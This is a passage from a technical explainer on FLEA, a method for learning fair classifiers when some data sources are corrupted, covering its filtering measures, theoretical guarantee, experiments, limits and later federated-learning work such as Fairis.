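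Checking a finished classifier takes more records, but still a manageable number. To estimate the minority's approval rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the bank needs at most about 385 verified minority applicants not used in training, however large the training file is. If the minority is 10% of the population and the bank draws people at random, it has to verify about 3,850 people to find that many minority applicants.

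## How does FLEA learn fairly from several sources when some are corrupted?

FLEA, short for "fair learning against adversaries", compares the sources, discards those that differ from most of the others, and passes the remaining data to an ordinary fairness-aware learner. Iofinova and colleagues had in mind organisations such as hospital chains, which collect records from many sites or vendors and cannot be sure that every source is reliable.

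The adversary may now rewrite a corrupted source completely, including every minority record in it. If two of five equally sized sources are corrupted, it controls 40% of the data. But more than half of the sources stay clean, and the learner knows which source each record came from. Lampert (2023), in *Robust Learning from Multiple Sources*, says this setting makes the adversary's task harder rather than making learning easier, because the adversary can change only the sources it controls.

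The four-district bank shows why this helps. Suppose five branches each send in a file, the true population is Population E, and the adversary makes two of the files look like Population W. Everyone from East then belongs to the minority in three files and to the majority in the other two. A bank that knows most of its branches are reliable can tell that E is the true population. But if the bank merges the files and drops the branch names, the adversary can use the 40% of records it controls to balance the East and West applicants as before, and the impossibility result applies again.

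Having many sources helps only if each one is large enough to show what its population looks like. Lampert points out that if every source held a single record, the problem would be the same as learning from one dataset.

### Three ways to compare two sources

The group in Austria had filtered sources before, but only to protect accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert, in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), compared each source with a reference dataset known to be clean. In 2020, together with Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh, they found a way to do without the reference dataset. Their new method trusts a source if it is close enough to at least half of the others. Both methods measure closeness by discrepancy, the first of the three measures that FLEA uses:

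- discrepancy: the largest difference, over all classifiers in the class, between a classifier's error rate on one source and its error rate on the other
- disparity: the same, but for the demographic parity gap instead of the error rate
- disbalance: the difference between the minority shares of the two sources

Disparity uses the signed gap, so a classifier that favours the majority by 10 points on one source and the minority by 10 points on the other contributes 20 points.

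In the first lending example, the 40 fictitious applicants changed the unfair classifier's measured error rate by half a percentage point, but they changed its measured gap by about 14 points and the minority share by 3.6 points. Disparity detects such an attack even when discrepancy misses it. Disparity is calculated without the correct answers, though, so discrepancy is the only one of the three measures that false labels affect.

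FLEA includes disbalance because the learner will merge the sources it keeps, and the gap in the merged data is not simply the average of the gaps in each source. Suppose one source has 900 majority and 100 minority applicants, and a rule approves 80% of each group. In a second source, the group sizes are reversed and the rule approves 20% of each group. The rule has no gap in either source, but in the merged data it approves 74% of the majority and 26% of the minority, a gap of 48 points.

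### Estimating disparity by training a classifier

Checking every classifier in the class is out of the question. Iofinova and colleagues instead train one classifier to do as badly as possible in opposite directions. On the first source its target is yes for the majority and no for the minority, and on the second source the reverse. They weight the records so that each group in each source counts equally. If e is the classifier's average error rate over these four groups, the two gaps differ by

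2 − 4e

If both sources come from the same population, a pattern that reveals group membership in the first source reveals it equally well in the second, where the target is the opposite. Using the pattern therefore helps the classifier on one source and hurts it equally on the other, so its error rate e stays near 50% and the disparity near zero. An error rate of 40% would mean a disparity of 0.4, and an error rate of zero would mean the maximum disparity of 2.

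The learner measures discrepancy similarly. It flips every label in one source, merges that source with the other, and trains a classifier on the result. A low error rate means that the labels in the two sources conflict.

Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers, so FLEA approximates it with logistic regression. This can only underestimate the true disparity, since another classifier might give a larger value than the one training found. The theorem about FLEA assumes exact values, so strictly speaking it does not cover the program that Iofinova and colleagues ran.

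### The filter

FLEA adds the three measures for every pair of sources. In the following invented example, sources D and E are corrupted in the same way. The score of 0.90 for A and D might consist of a discrepancy of 0.20, a disparity of 0.60 and a disbalance of 0.10.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Third-smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.12 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
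| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| E | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.86 |

For each source, FLEA takes the third-smallest score in its row, counting the zero for the source's comparison with itself. It then keeps the three sources with the lowest of these scores, here A, B and C.

D and E are more alike than any two clean sources, so a filter that compared each source only with its nearest neighbour would rate them as the most reliable. Using the third-smallest score prevents this, because a source must resemble two others for that score to be low. Since only one other source is corrupted, D or E can pass the filter only by resembling a clean source on all three measures, in which case keeping it does little harm.

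The user doesn't have to know how many sources are clean, only that a majority are. By default, FLEA keeps the smallest possible majority, such as 3 of 5 sources or 26 of 51. This can waste good data. If only 5 of 51 sources are corrupted, FLEA discards at least 20 clean ones, unless the user has reason to set a higher number to keep.

### The guarantee

The theorem applies to any class of finite VC dimension d and any adversary that leaves more than half of the N sources clean. Each source has n examples. The clean sources need not come from exactly the target population, but no event may differ in probability by more than η between a clean source's population and the target, either overall or within one group. This η is the source variation. If 18η < P₀ and n is large enough, then with a probability as close to 1 as the user chooses, every classifier's risk and gap measured on the kept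 data differ from the true values by at most

order η + order 1/√n

ignoring logarithms. With identical clean populations, η is zero and the error vanishes as the sources grow. Because the result holds for every classifier at once, any learner that finds an accurate and fair classifier on the kept data has found one for the population.

The proof uses the fact that any two majorities of the sources must overlap. With five sources, at least three are clean, and on large samples all clean sources have low scores with one another. So at least three sources have a low third-smallest score, and every source that FLEA keeps must have one too. A kept source is therefore close to at least three sources, including itself. At most two sources are corrupted, so at least one of those three is clean. Even if the adversary altered a kept source, every classifier's risk and gap on it are therefore close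 to their values on a clean source, which are close to the true values. The last step shows that this still holds when the kept sources are merged, using disbalance to rule out the 48-point discrepancy in the example above.

### How demanding the conditions are

For a 10% minority, 18η < P₀ means that η must be below 0.0056. If 60% of the target population would repay, the share in each clean source's population must be between 59.4% and 60.6%, and the same tolerance applies to every other characteristic. Branches in different towns would rarely be so similar.

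The constant in front of η is also large. For a 10% minority, η = 0.001 and unlimited data, the full bound in Iofinova and colleagues' appendix allows the measured gap to be wrong by 0.25. Most of this comes from a term of order η/P₀, so small groups are again the hardest to protect.

Sampling error is a bigger obstacle. The explicit bound contains a margin

s = 16 √( 2(d ln(2en/d) + ln(144N/δ)) / ((P₀ − η)n) )

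where δ is the permitted failure probability, and allows an error of more than 7s in the measured gap. The largest of the datasets that Iofinova and colleagues split at random, adult, has about 7,815 training examples per source when there are five sources, and its smaller group is 33.2% of the data. With η = 0, δ = 0.05 and the simplest possible class, d = 1, s is about 2.0. The bound then permits an error above 14 in a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Each source would need about half a billion examples before the bound fell below 1, and more for the linear classifiers in the tests, whose VC dimension is far higher.

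The theorem shows that enough data from a clean majority of sources overcomes the single-dataset impossibility. It doesn't cover datasets of the size people actually have, for which the evidence is experimental.

### Tests

Iofinova and colleagues used five datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. They split four at random into equal sources: adult (predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000), COMPAS (predicting reoffending), a drug-use dataset and a German credit dataset. The fifth, US census data from 2018, is divided by state into 51 sources, so its clean sources differ by more than chance.

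They tried eleven data manipulations. Some flip or shuffle group membership, flip the correct answers, or replace one with the other. Two imitate the poisoning attack of Mehrabi and colleagues. One picks a manipulation at random for each source, and one is a control that changes nothing. They repeated every experiment ten times and reported the lowest accuracy and the lowest fairness across the manipulations. Fairness here is 100 minus the demographic parity gap in percentage points. The table gives accuracy first, then fairness, for a learner that penalises unfairness during training.

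| Data | Corrupted sources | No filter | FLEA | Clean sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 of 5 | 66.2% / 77.6 | 70.2% / 97.9 | 70.3% / 98.2 |
| COMPAS | 2 of 5 | 63.1% / 78.9 | 65.9% / 94.5 | 66.2% / 96.2 |
| Drug use | 2 of 5 | 60.0% / 72.3 | 64.3% / 92.6 | 64.4% / 93.6 |
| German credit | 2 of 5 | 58.0% / 78.7 | 65.9% / 93.4 | 67.3% / 94.4 |
| US census | 20 of 51 | 71.2% / 73.4 | 75.3% / 99.4 | 75.3% / 99.7 |
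| US census | 25 of 51 | 58.2% / 73.9 | 74.0% / 94.2 | 75.1% / 99.6 |

On the adult dataset, the corrupted data gave the unprotected learner a gap of 22 points, and FLEA reduced it to 2. The 2020 filter raised accuracy on adult a little but left fairness at 77.6, and it had no noticeable effect on the other datasets. The filter uses a threshold from a theoretical bound, and with so little data it almost never rejects a source. FLEA avoids this problem by ranking sources instead of applying a threshold. Training one classifier per source and letting them vote beat the 2020 filter on adult, with a fairness of 90.9, but with 25 corrupted census sources its fairness fell to 60.4, below that of the unprotected learner.

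The census results are the most convincing, partly because the states are unlikely to satisfy the theorem's condition on η. Women and men are nearly equal in number in the census data, so the limit is about 0.027, and the share of people earning more than $50,000 probably varies between states by more than that on its own. FLEA still came close to the clean-data result with 20 corrupted sources. With 25, one short of a majority, the gap rose to about 6 points.

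In the adult dataset, 76.1% of people earn $50,000 or less, so a rule that answers no for everyone would be more accurate than any entry in the adult row and would have no fairness gap. The same is true of a rule that approves everyone in the German credit data, where 70% are good risks. So on these two datasets, FLEA restored the performance of a learner that wasn't useful even without corruption. On the census data, the best constant rule would reach only about 65% accuracy.

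None of the tested manipulations was designed to get past FLEA's three measures. The theorem covers such attacks, but only with far more data. With realistic amounts of data, an adversary who knows the filter could try to stay just within the normal variation between clean sources. The tests do not measure how much unfairness that would cause.

FLEA can also select the sources for a more complex model. Iofinova and colleagues filtered with linear classifiers and then trained decision trees on the remaining sources. Fairness on the adult dataset was 92.1, compared with 93.3 when using only clean sources, but on the German credit data it was 84.4, compared with 92.8. FLEA's guarantee does not cover this shortcut, because a decision tree can distinguish some sources that no linear classifier can.

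### Which measures matter

Removing discrepancy from the filter reduced performance the most. On the adult data, worst-case accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.7% and fairness from 98.2 to 91.2. Removing disparity lowered fairness from 93.0 to 88.9 on the drug data but did not change it on the adult data. Removing disbalance made almost no difference anywhere. With discrepancy alone, however, fairness on the adult data was only 89.2, so the filter also needs either disparity or disbalance there to check the groups.

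Iofinova and colleagues write that dropping disparity would have been beneficial with 25 of 51 census sources corrupted. Their table supports this only for accuracy, which rises from 74.0% to 75.0%. Fairness falls from 94.2 to 89.9, which is a poor result for a method whose purpose is fairness. They explain that disparity is harder to estimate from small samples than the other two measures, which may still account for the lower accuracy when it is included.

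### Limits

The guarantee covers only demographic parity. Iofinova and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to extending it to equal opportunity, but they have not proved that it extends. FLEA also must train two classifiers for every pair of sources, which means 2,550 for 51 sources and about a million for 1,000.

The need for a clean majority is harder to remove. If half the bank's branches describe Population E and half describe Population W, the bank can again only guess which is real. The bank also can't confirm from the files that most of them are clean. If most suppliers share the same error, perhaps because their records reflect the same past prejudice, FLEA will treat the error as correct and may discard data from the few suppliers who got it right. It may also discard data from an honest supplier whose customers are unusual, which is a problem if that supplier holds much of the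 data on a minority.

### Later work

FLEA needs all the data in one place. In federated learning, the suppliers, called clients, keep their records and send only model updates to a central server, so the server can't compare the datasets directly. Recent papers combine fairness with protection against malicious clients in this setting, but often define fairness differently. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2025) discards the updates with the largest and smallest norms, and *FUSE* (2026) screens updates with a more refined method. Both aim for q-fairness, which gives more weight to clients for whom the model performs badly. A model can perform equally well for every client and still discriminate by gender within each client's data.

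*Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) does address group fairness. Each client reports the equal opportunity gap of its own model. The server subtracts that gap from a constant slightly above 1 and weights the client's update in proportion to the result. With a constant of 1.01 and three clients whose gaps are 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the first gets about 9% of the total weight instead of a third. The server also caps the size of each update. Trivedi and colleagues prove that a more biased client always has less influence on the shared model, and a computer has checked the proofs.

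This limits a client's influence but not the unfairness of the final model, so it does not improve on FLEA's guarantee. In a test on Taiwanese credit data, the attacker's weight fell from 0.210 to 0.048, but the honest clients' gaps stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method. Trivedi and colleagues also assume that malicious clients report their gaps honestly, even though these clients may train their models however they like. Even an honest report may not help if the client's records are false.
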